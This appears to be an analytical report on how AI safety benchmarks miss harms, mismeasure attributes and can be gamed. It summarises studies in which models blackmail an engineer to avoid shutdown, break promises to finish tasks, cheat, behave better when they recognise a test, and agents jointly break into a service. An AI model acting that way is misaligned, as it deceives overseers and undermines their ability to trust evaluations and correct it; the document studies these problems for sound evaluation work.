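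Two projects show that researchers can find harms that tests of single answers miss. In one, researchers had language models write large numbers of new tests, which can reveal behaviour that nobody had asked about. The other, LLMArena, puts several AI agents together. Yu and colleagues credit this kind of work with revealing that some larger models behave worse than smaller ones and that agents can follow each other like a herd.

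Two out of 210 is a very small share, but benchmarks may not be a good way to discover new harms. A benchmark has to be the same for every model, and designers can't write a standard question about something they haven't thought of. Red teaming, monitoring and users' complaints are better at finding surprises, and Yu and colleagues' count covers only benchmarks. Once someone has found a new harm, a benchmark works well for checking whether the next model causes it too. Developers can reasonably use fixed tests this way as long as they don't treat a good score as evidence that no surprises remain.

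It would help if benchmark designers said what they had left out. For the 66% of benchmarks without such a statement, readers have to work out the gaps from the questions, and someone choosing a chatbot for a bank is unlikely to read every question.

### What regulators list and what companies study

Prandi and colleagues compared what benchmarks cover with what the EU's code asks developers to consider. They used a language model to match each of 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks to the code's 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. To check the method, experts labelled 597 of the questions, and the model's labels matched theirs fairly well. The table shows some of the results.

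| Capability or propensity in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | More than 100,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting without human oversight | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
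| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

The zeros that Prandi and colleagues found show that a company can't satisfy the EU's code with these six benchmarks, but they don't show that nobody tests for the risks. The zeros look alarming, particularly the last one, because they were published about 11 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. But four of the six benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, and nobody would expect such tests to include a question about evading human control. Developers test for some of these abilities in other ways. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both assess whether their models can automate AI research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out specialised and often confidential evaluations.

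The large numbers of hallucination and bias questions are also less reassuring than they look. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, which contains academic and professional exam questions. Prandi and colleagues count a wrong answer to these as a hallucination, but a model that gets a chemistry question wrong may just not know the chemistry. About 96% of the bias questions come from one benchmark, BBQ. It is large enough to detect a fairly slight bias, but only in the situations and the nine protected characteristics it covers.

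Combining categories can hide a gap. Prandi and colleagues calculate that 88% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, but they count hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. A company could truthfully report the 88% figure while having almost no evidence on whether its model can persuade people.

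Research papers show a similar imbalance. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies' papers in that group were mostly about training models to behave well and testing them before release.

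Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright. These came up in only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. After dividing credit for joint papers, they counted 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation. Only 6 company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

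The percentages are shares of all research on generative AI, most of which has nothing to do with safety, so they are easy to misread. Strauss and colleagues also searched only titles and abstracts for keywords. Their behavioural list included "addictive" and "sycophancy", so the search could have missed a paper about loneliness or overreliance. They left out system cards, and their sample ends a month before OpenAI's sycophantic update. Company research may look different now. Still, the figures are good evidence that, until early 2025, these companies published little about what happens to people after a model is released.

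Outsiders can't easily study slow or widespread harms because, as Strauss and colleagues point out, companies hold the conversation logs and incident reports needed to see them. Anyone with access to a model can test how it answers a prompt, but outsiders can't find out how thousands of its users changed over a year unless the company shares its data.

### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, offer a way to organize the missing evidence. Writing at Google DeepMind, they propose to evaluate AI at three levels, and use misinformation as an example:

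- Capability: how often does the system produce false statements?
- Human interaction: do people believe them? This depends on who uses the system, what they use it for, and whether the product clearly labels what AI has made.
- Systemic impact: does the system damage public knowledge or trust in the media? This depends partly on whether a society has fact-checkers and other sources that people trust.

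Most safety tests are at the capability level. Such tests can give early warning, but a false statement that is harmless to an expert checking a draft may do a patient great harm. Evaluators can take the levels in any order, and one study can cover more than one level. When a red team tries to get dangerous instructions from a model, the answers are evidence about the model's capabilities. If the team also records how hard it would be for an ordinary person to get those instructions, it learns something about human interaction too.

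The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers working with hazardous materials in confined industrial processes used to examine each component separately and add up the results. Weidinger and colleagues argue that this fails in complex systems where people and software interact freely, because the way the parts combine can cause accidents. The Hugging Face break-in fits this description. OpenAI had tested its agents' isolated environment, but the agents combined several unknown flaws in a service connected to it and then worked together.

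The three levels would also help in studying the bank's customers who have valid complaints but give up because the chatbot never offers to transfer them to a person. At the capability level, the bank could send the chatbot a hundred complaints and count how often it offers a transfer. The bank could then ask 50 people with real complaints to use the chatbot, and see how many give up and why. A systemic study would check whether fewer valid complaints reach the authorities after banks adopt chatbots, even though the banks make as many mistakes as before. The bank could finish the first two studies in about a month, but the third would need a regulator or researcher with records from many banks.

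## Do safety scores measure what their names say?

Suppose the bank wants a chatbot that treats customers fairly, so it picks the model with the best score on BBQ, a popular test for social bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a BBQ question: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might say John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, so the bank may have picked the model that is best at reading comprehension.

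Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is named after. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the issue arises whenever people interpret a test as a measure of something they haven't defined in directly measurable terms. This applies to nearly everything in a safety report. For example, the claim that a set of multiple-choice questions measures fairness needs a supporting argument, unlike the claim that a ruler measures length.

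A test can be too narrow, as xAI's refusal test was when the company accidentally ran it only in English. A score can also partly reflect something the test isn't meant to measure, as BBQ's bias score reflects reasoning ability. Or a score can combine several attributes that don't rise and fall together, in which case it has no single meaning even if every question is good.

Researchers look for the first fault by comparing a test's questions with a written definition of the attribute. For the other two, they give many models many tests and see which scores correlate. Tests of the same attribute should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity), and tests of different attributes should agree less (discriminant validity). The usual measure is a rank correlation, which is +1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed.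 A buyer would most like to know whether the score predicts what the model does in real use, which is also the hardest thing to check.

Most benchmark designers have done little to show that their scores measure what they claim to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, including that of "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance. The review ends with 2024 and covers all kinds of benchmark, so its figures may not apply to today's safety tests.

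### Scores that rise with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far safety scores simply reflect a model's general ability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' ability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, reversing the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

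| Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions that contain the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions that don't | −0.37 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with ability. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, see its ETHICS score rise, and report that as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But sycophancy and dangerous knowledge got worse as models became more capable.

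A benchmark can still be useful despite a high correlation. A model that repeats fewer myths is more truthful whatever the reason, and the bank's customers would benefit from a more capable chatbot that misquoted fewer fees. Ren and colleagues object mainly to developers taking credit for safety work when the improvement would have come anyway. Their results for ETHICS raise a different concern, because the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, and someone can recognise fraud and still commit it.

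These models were from 2024 and earlier. In September 2026, Desai and colleagues published a broader study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They too found that ethics and bias benchmarks correlated more strongly with tests of ability than with each other. BBQ's accuracy score was closer to the reasoning tests than to the other bias tests. Companies often report that score as their only bias result for a new commercial model.

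Another bias benchmark gives the model a person's race, gender, age and education, and asks it to guess whether the person earns more than $50,000. The benchmark penalises differences between groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may therefore do worse, which would explain why this score fell as knowledge scores rose.

Safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly, particularly those for refusal and bias. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of bad design, since two researchers can reasonably define bias differently. More worryingly, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A multiple-choice refusal test, for instance, agreed more with other multiple-choice tests than with refusal tests that used written answers.

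Tests of refusal and over-refusal clearly measured different things, so reporting both gives readers extra information. Models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal.

### A perfect record of crying wolf

The scoring rule can spoil a test even if the questions are sound. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks for AI agents in July, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, has a model read 571 records of what agents did and label each as safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

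F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored 0.702, barely more than the program. A bank that used F1 to choose a monitor for its agents might therefore buy one that flags every payment.

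Statisticians have long known about this problem with F1, and it is easy to fix by using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records that a model classifies correctly. The program would score 0.5 on this measure, the same as random guessing.

The other benchmarks test models as agents. InjecAgent measures resistance to instructions hidden in what the agent reads, and AgentHarm measures whether the agent carries out harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues had results for 18 models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The table shows four of those models, and 1 is the safest score.

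| Model | R-Judge, safe records recognised | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst at recognising safe records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so this small model may score well partly because it fails at the tasks it attempts. The tests measure different behaviour, so they can disagree and still be valid. But a developer who picks a model by its "agent-safety score" may choose a different one depending on the benchmark.

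The audit also found that, among models with similar knowledge scores, those from different companies still differed in safety, so the safety tests were measuring something besides general ability. Wang and colleagues are rightly cautious about how much 18 models can show. With seven models, they had found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 the correlation was +0.02.

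### HarmBench and the search for one attribute

The tendency to refuse harmful requests seems the safety attribute most likely to be a single thing. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is. They used a strict account of validity, in which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores.

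They used results from HELM Safety, a suite of five safety benchmarks from Stanford that reports one average per model. Four of the five could plausibly measure harmful refusal. On three of those, models passed 92% to 94% of the prompts on average. Such tests are saturated, which means that nearly every model passes nearly everything and the scores hardly separate them. That left HarmBench, where the average was 67%. After dropping two of its 400 prompts, Stewart and colleagues had a table of passes and failures for 81 models on 398 prompts:

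- 199 standard prompts, which ask for something harmful directly
- 99 contextual prompts, which put the request in a longer scenario
- 100 copyright prompts, which ask the model to reproduce protected text

Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, so a mixed pattern of passes and failures doesn't by itself show that several attributes are at work. Stewart and colleagues dealt with this by using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

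P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's refusal ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates more able models from less able ones. If refusing harmful prompts is a single attribute, one θ per model should predict the results about as well as possible. Otherwise, each model needs a separate θ for each attribute involved.

To find out, they hid 20% of the results, fitted each version to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden results. They did this five times with different splits. They judged the predictions mainly by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability predicted for the actual outcome. If a version predicted a 90% chance of a pass, the loss is 0.11 if the model passed and 2.30 if it failed, so log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Predicting 50% every time would give a loss of 0.693.

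The last column turns each log-loss back into a probability, the (geometric) average chance that the version gave to the true result.

| Version | Log-loss | Average chance given to the true result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, basic form | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, best form | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |

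Three dimensions predicted better than the best single dimension in all five splits. The fair comparison is with 0.322 rather than 0.470. An even simpler one-dimensional version scored 0.330, so the 0.470 probably reflects a poor fit more than it reflects refusal. Seven dimensions predicted slightly better than three but needed more parameters, and Stewart and colleagues preferred three.

The copyright prompts seem to cause most of the trouble. Whether a model recites a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising danger. When Stewart and colleagues removed these prompts, two dimensions still beat one in every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. Abilities on the standard and contextual prompts also correlated at 0.785. One could reasonably argue that the remaining 298 prompts come close to measuring a single tendency.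 Stewart and colleagues say that the remaining gap doesn't establish two distinct attributes.

The full score can still mislead badly. A model that passes all 298 ordinary prompts but recites every copyrighted text would score 75%. So would a model that never recites any of the texts but helps with 100 of those prompts, including some about chemical weapons.

A second check compared models from different companies. If HarmBench measures one attribute, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall refusal ability should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, but on 13 prompts their chances differed. When Stewart and colleagues instead matched models on their ability within each type of prompt, only one prompt still showed a difference. This is consistent with the idea that combining different abilities into one score had created the differences, but doesn't prove it, because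 the narrower matching can also hide real differences between the companies.

Stewart and colleagues list many limits. Their 81 models are the ones HELM happened to include, many are close relatives, and only 21 came from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. Two language models graded the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as a failure unless both gave it a perfect grade. They didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring or on another benchmark. They can reject a single dimension for these models but can't say how many dimensions there are. But HELM's users still have a practical problem, because three of the four refusal tests no longer separate the models and the fourth mixes refusal with memory.

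### Training towards the test

The discussion so far has not considered that developers have a reason to want high scores and can train a model on examples much like the test questions.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic tried this. Its test put a model in fictional situations that tempted it to misbehave, for instance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to 3%, and a larger set of those lowered it to about 1%.

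Training on cases like those in the blackmail test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

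The developer had more success with training examples that looked nothing like the test. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. With about a twenty-eighth as much training text, the model did as well on the original test and better on the broader audit. The test was still informative here because they had not trained the model on anything resembling it.

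Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train on the test when the problem is one particular jailbreak, since the test and the problem are then nearly the same. Doing so causes trouble when the test uses a few scenarios to represent a broad attribute such as good character. OpenAI's work on emotional reliance may be a milder case, since the company graded the model with the same guides it had used in training, and the automated tests showed a larger improvement than clinicians found.

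A model might also learn a more general lesson from training, which is to do whatever graders reward. Such a model is hard to detect, because it behaves the same as one that shares its developer's aims as long as graders reward what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means, and the other that graders reward honesty. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

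| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing graders reward completion | Broke it, believing graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's behavior depended much more on the grader's apparent preferences. Across a set of coding tests, later versions also tended to favor the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. These versions came from a training run without any safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The 9% is as worrying as the 87% for anyone reading a safety score, because an honesty test given only to the second copy would have made the model look trustworthy.

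### Models that recognise a test

Models can adjust their behavior for graders only if they detect that they are being tested, and they increasingly detect it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models it covers, a simple detector can use the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

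Noticing a test can raise or lower a model's safety score. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well leading models detect tests, points out that a model may behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that the ability to detect a test doesn't always come with a tendency to act differently because of it.

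Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read its internal states, and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because if the model behaved better when it suspected a test, the audit results make it look safer than it is, but the 43% could also include choices unrelated to safety.

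In a November experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. After peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model cheated in 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but the experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

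OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrong had the largest gaps.

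These two results may be compatible. The sentence that peralice added also said what the benchmark measured, so Fable 5.2 may have reacted to that information more than to the word "benchmark". In either case, a developer can't correct for test awareness by adjusting a score by a fixed amount, because the effect depends on what the model infers the tester wants. OpenAI has started to track the gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

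### What an imperfect score is good for

Even with these faults, the tests are worth keeping because they can show when a model gets worse. Suppose the bank's supplier updates the model, and the number of jailbreaks that succeed on the same 1,000 prompts rises from 4 to 40. The bank can tell that something has gone wrong without a theory of refusal. The prompts may be too narrow or partly measure memory, but that was equally true before the update, so those faults can't easily explain the increase, though a different grader could.

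Saturated tests can also show when a new version of a model has become worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The paper notes that saturation makes small differences between top models hard to interpret but doesn't prove a benchmark invalid. If every good model scores 94% on a test, the test is useless for choosing among them, but a new version of one of those models that drops to 80% has a problem.

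A rise in a safety score is weaker evidence of a real change than a fall of the same size, because developers try to raise their scores and hardly anybody tries to lower them. A rise may come from training on similar cases or from a model that has learned what graders like. A company can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training, as Anthropic did with its broader audits.

Buyers can also use a score to rank models if they say what the ranking is for. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate jailbreak test on 19 models. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the two correlated at 0.72, though the uncertainty range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so their scores should correlate. A bank worried that employees might misuse an agent could reasonably consult AgentHarm, but InjecAgent would be better for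 assessing the risk from hidden instructions in customers' emails.

Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models on overall safety, and that this is sometimes enough. The bank could use HELM's average to cut twenty candidates to five, then look at their separate results for the behaviour that matters most to a bank, which probably wouldn't include copyright.

This defence depends on people remembering a score's purpose, but people tend to pass scores on without mentioning it. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that relies on an automated service to score text for toxicity. Evaluators adopted the benchmark as a standard and built it into larger test suites despite the service's known biases. A manager who reads "toxicity: 2%" in a report has probably never heard of the service that produced the number.

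## Does testing some harms lead organizations to neglect others?

Even a bank that understood every fault of its jailbreak test would probably keep using it, because organizations have practical reasons to want something they can check. A manager has to either release a new version on Monday or hold it back. Reinforcement learning can favour better answers only if something ranks them. If the bank's supplier updates its model every two weeks, a program can resend the 1,000 jailbreak prompts and grade the answers within an hour, while a person who spent two minutes on each answer would need 33 hours. Courts also expect records, and a company with dated test results can at least show what it checked.

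The historian Theodore Porter adds a political reason in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), arguing that officials turn to numbers mainly when outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict rules for weighing the costs and benefits of dams because powerful opponents, such as railway companies and rival agencies, kept attacking its decisions. Numbers can appeal to people who worry about safety for the same reason. OpenAI's testers had only an impression to set against the favourable user data for the flattering version of GPT-4o, and a failed test would have given them stronger evidence.

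In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described what happens when outsiders demand such evidence from everyone. He observed that auditors can rarely judge the quality of a hospital's or university's work directly, so they check the organization's system for controlling quality. The organization then rearranges its work to produce records that auditors can check. Outsiders may feel more confident even if the work is no better.

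AI developers now face a demand of this kind. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors who make sure the company fixes any problems. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

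The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into other systems as risks. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed break-ins of this kind. None of the named risks covers emotional dependence or wrong medical advice. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A bank chatbot that never offers to connect a complaining customer to a person may be working as intended. The companies can add other risks, but with less than two months to write minimum standards, they will probably start with the named ones, for which they already have tests.

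### When one task has a score and another doesn't

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how rewarding one task can hurt another. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover.

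In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The worker earns

pay = fixed wage + a × measured result

where a is the strength of the incentive. An hour is equally tiring whichever task the worker spends it on. If a is above zero, an hour on the measured task earns extra money and an hour on the unmeasured task earns nothing, so the worker drops the unmeasured task completely. If a is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. This depends on an assumption that people will do a certain amount of work willingly, without extra pay.

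Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract can therefore be a fixed wage, even if the employer has a good measure of one task. In one version, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. In another version, which is closer to safety work, the value of the job is the sum of two parts, each with diminishing returns. The best contract for an employee is then a fixed wage as long as doing both tasks is worth more than doing only one.

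Launch rules can create such an incentive even without bonuses. If a failed jailbreak test can stop a launch but a rise in wrong fees can't, a team with a deadline will work on jailbreaks.

To see how much this can cost, suppose a safety team has 10 units of effort to divide between a harm that it tests for and an equally serious harm that it doesn't, and that

harm prevented = √(effort on tested harm) + √(effort on untested harm)

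The square roots mean that the first hours spent on a harm achieve more than later ones.

| Effort on tested harm | Effort on untested harm | Tested harm prevented | Total harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the team stops splitting its work evenly and works only on the tested harm, the result in its safety report improves by 41%, but the total harm the team prevents falls by 29%, which the report would not show.

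These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on several assumptions. One is that the team's total effort is fixed at 10 units, although a test may also make people work harder. But a team that worked only on the tested harm would need twice as much effort, 20 units, to prevent as much harm as the even split.

The two harms may also differ in seriousness. If the tested harm matters three times as much, the best split is 9 units to 1, which prevents 10 units of harm. Putting everything into the tested harm prevents 9.49, only 5% less, while an even split prevents 8.94. A company that ignored a minor harm to work on reducing the risk from nerve agents would do better than one that split its effort equally. Neglecting the untested harm does much damage only if that harm is serious, and the company may not know how serious it is because it hasn't measured it.

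Work on one harm can also help with another. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best incentive when both tasks get some effort. If the measure has no random error, it reduces to

a = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how fast the cost of further effort on one task rises as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the ratio in brackets is 0.5, the tasks compete for attention and the best incentive is 0.5. If the ratio is 1, the best incentive is zero. If work on one task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.5, the best incentive rises to 1.5. The ratio may well be negative for some pairs of harms, since a team that builds simulated users for its jailbreak tests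 can adapt them to test for emotional dependence.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers, and offer strong incentives only to those doing the easily measured ones. The bank could have one team whose pay depends on its jailbreak score and another, on a fixed salary, that reads complaints. But a manager still has to divide the money between the teams, and if the directors judge that manager by the jailbreak score, the manager has an incentive to underfund the team that reads complaints.

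### Neglected harms and corrupted scores

Even an accurate test can draw attention away from what it doesn't measure. This is often called the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, whose department tracked progress by counting enemy dead. In 1972, the pollster Daniel Yankelovich described it as a gradual process. People measure whatever is easy to measure and ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary number. Then they assume that what they can't measure isn't important, and eventually that it doesn't exist.

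The score itself can also become unreliable, as it did in Vietnam, where officers had reasons to inflate the counts. In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed what is now called Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control something. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed Campbell's law in the same decade, that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

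Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. Branford and Kraft give the example of Meta's Llama 4 models. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Training a model on cases like those in the test can also inflate its score, without any dishonesty.

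The two problems need different remedies. If the bank's supplier had trained its model on the 1,000 jailbreak prompts, the bank could write new prompts and get an accurate score again, but this would not fix the wrong fees. It might even make the neglect worse, because managers have more reason to reward a jailbreak score they can trust.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied both worries to AI in *What failure looks like* (2019), under the heading "You get what you measure". He notes that trial and error works very well for goals that someone can measure quickly. A machine-learning system can try many messages and count the results to learn which ones persuade people to vote for a candidate. It is much harder to train a system to help people work out what is true, because nobody can quickly score the result. Similarly, it is easier to train a system to lower the number of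 reported crimes than to prevent crime.

Christiano expects AI to make society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, while progress on other goals depends on slower human reasoning. At first, measurable proxies for those other goals work well, since one of the easiest ways to reduce reports of crime is to reduce crime. As the systems become more powerful, it becomes easier for them to suppress or manipulate the reports. In his account, people correct the proxies, the systems find ways around the corrections, and human judgement loses its influence over where society is going gradually rather than in a single disaster.

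Christiano's argument is a forecast. OpenAI's user ratings rewarded flattery, which fits the forecast on a small scale, but people noticed the flattery within days. The outcome he predicts requires people to miss such problems or find them too costly to fix. AI can help people notice them, because a language model can check a million conversations for signs of dependence and no human team could. But a developer who relies on this has replaced one proxy with another, and has to find out whether the model recognises dependence correctly.

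### The Texas City refinery

BP's refinery in Texas City is a well-known industrial example of misplaced confidence in a safety score. An explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had judged its safety record by how often individual workers got hurt. In Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), explains that such figures reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. They are a poor measure of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials from escaping, burning or exploding. A refinery's equipment can decay for years without causing an explosion, so the injury rate may fall even as an explosion becomes more likely.

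At the CSB's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, to review its safety culture. Izundu, in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, quotes the panel's conclusion that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety". The panel also warned that people can become complacent and "forget to be afraid" after a long period without an accident (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

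BP had warnings about its Texas City refinery, but most of them were in words rather than numbers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a 2002 study that warned of a major incident, a 2003 audit that found the site's infrastructure in poor condition, and a key risk for 2005 called "Texas City kills someone". Executives in London had received such audits and studies, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. The federal workplace safety agency also overlooked these risks. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and it had made only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City, in 1998.

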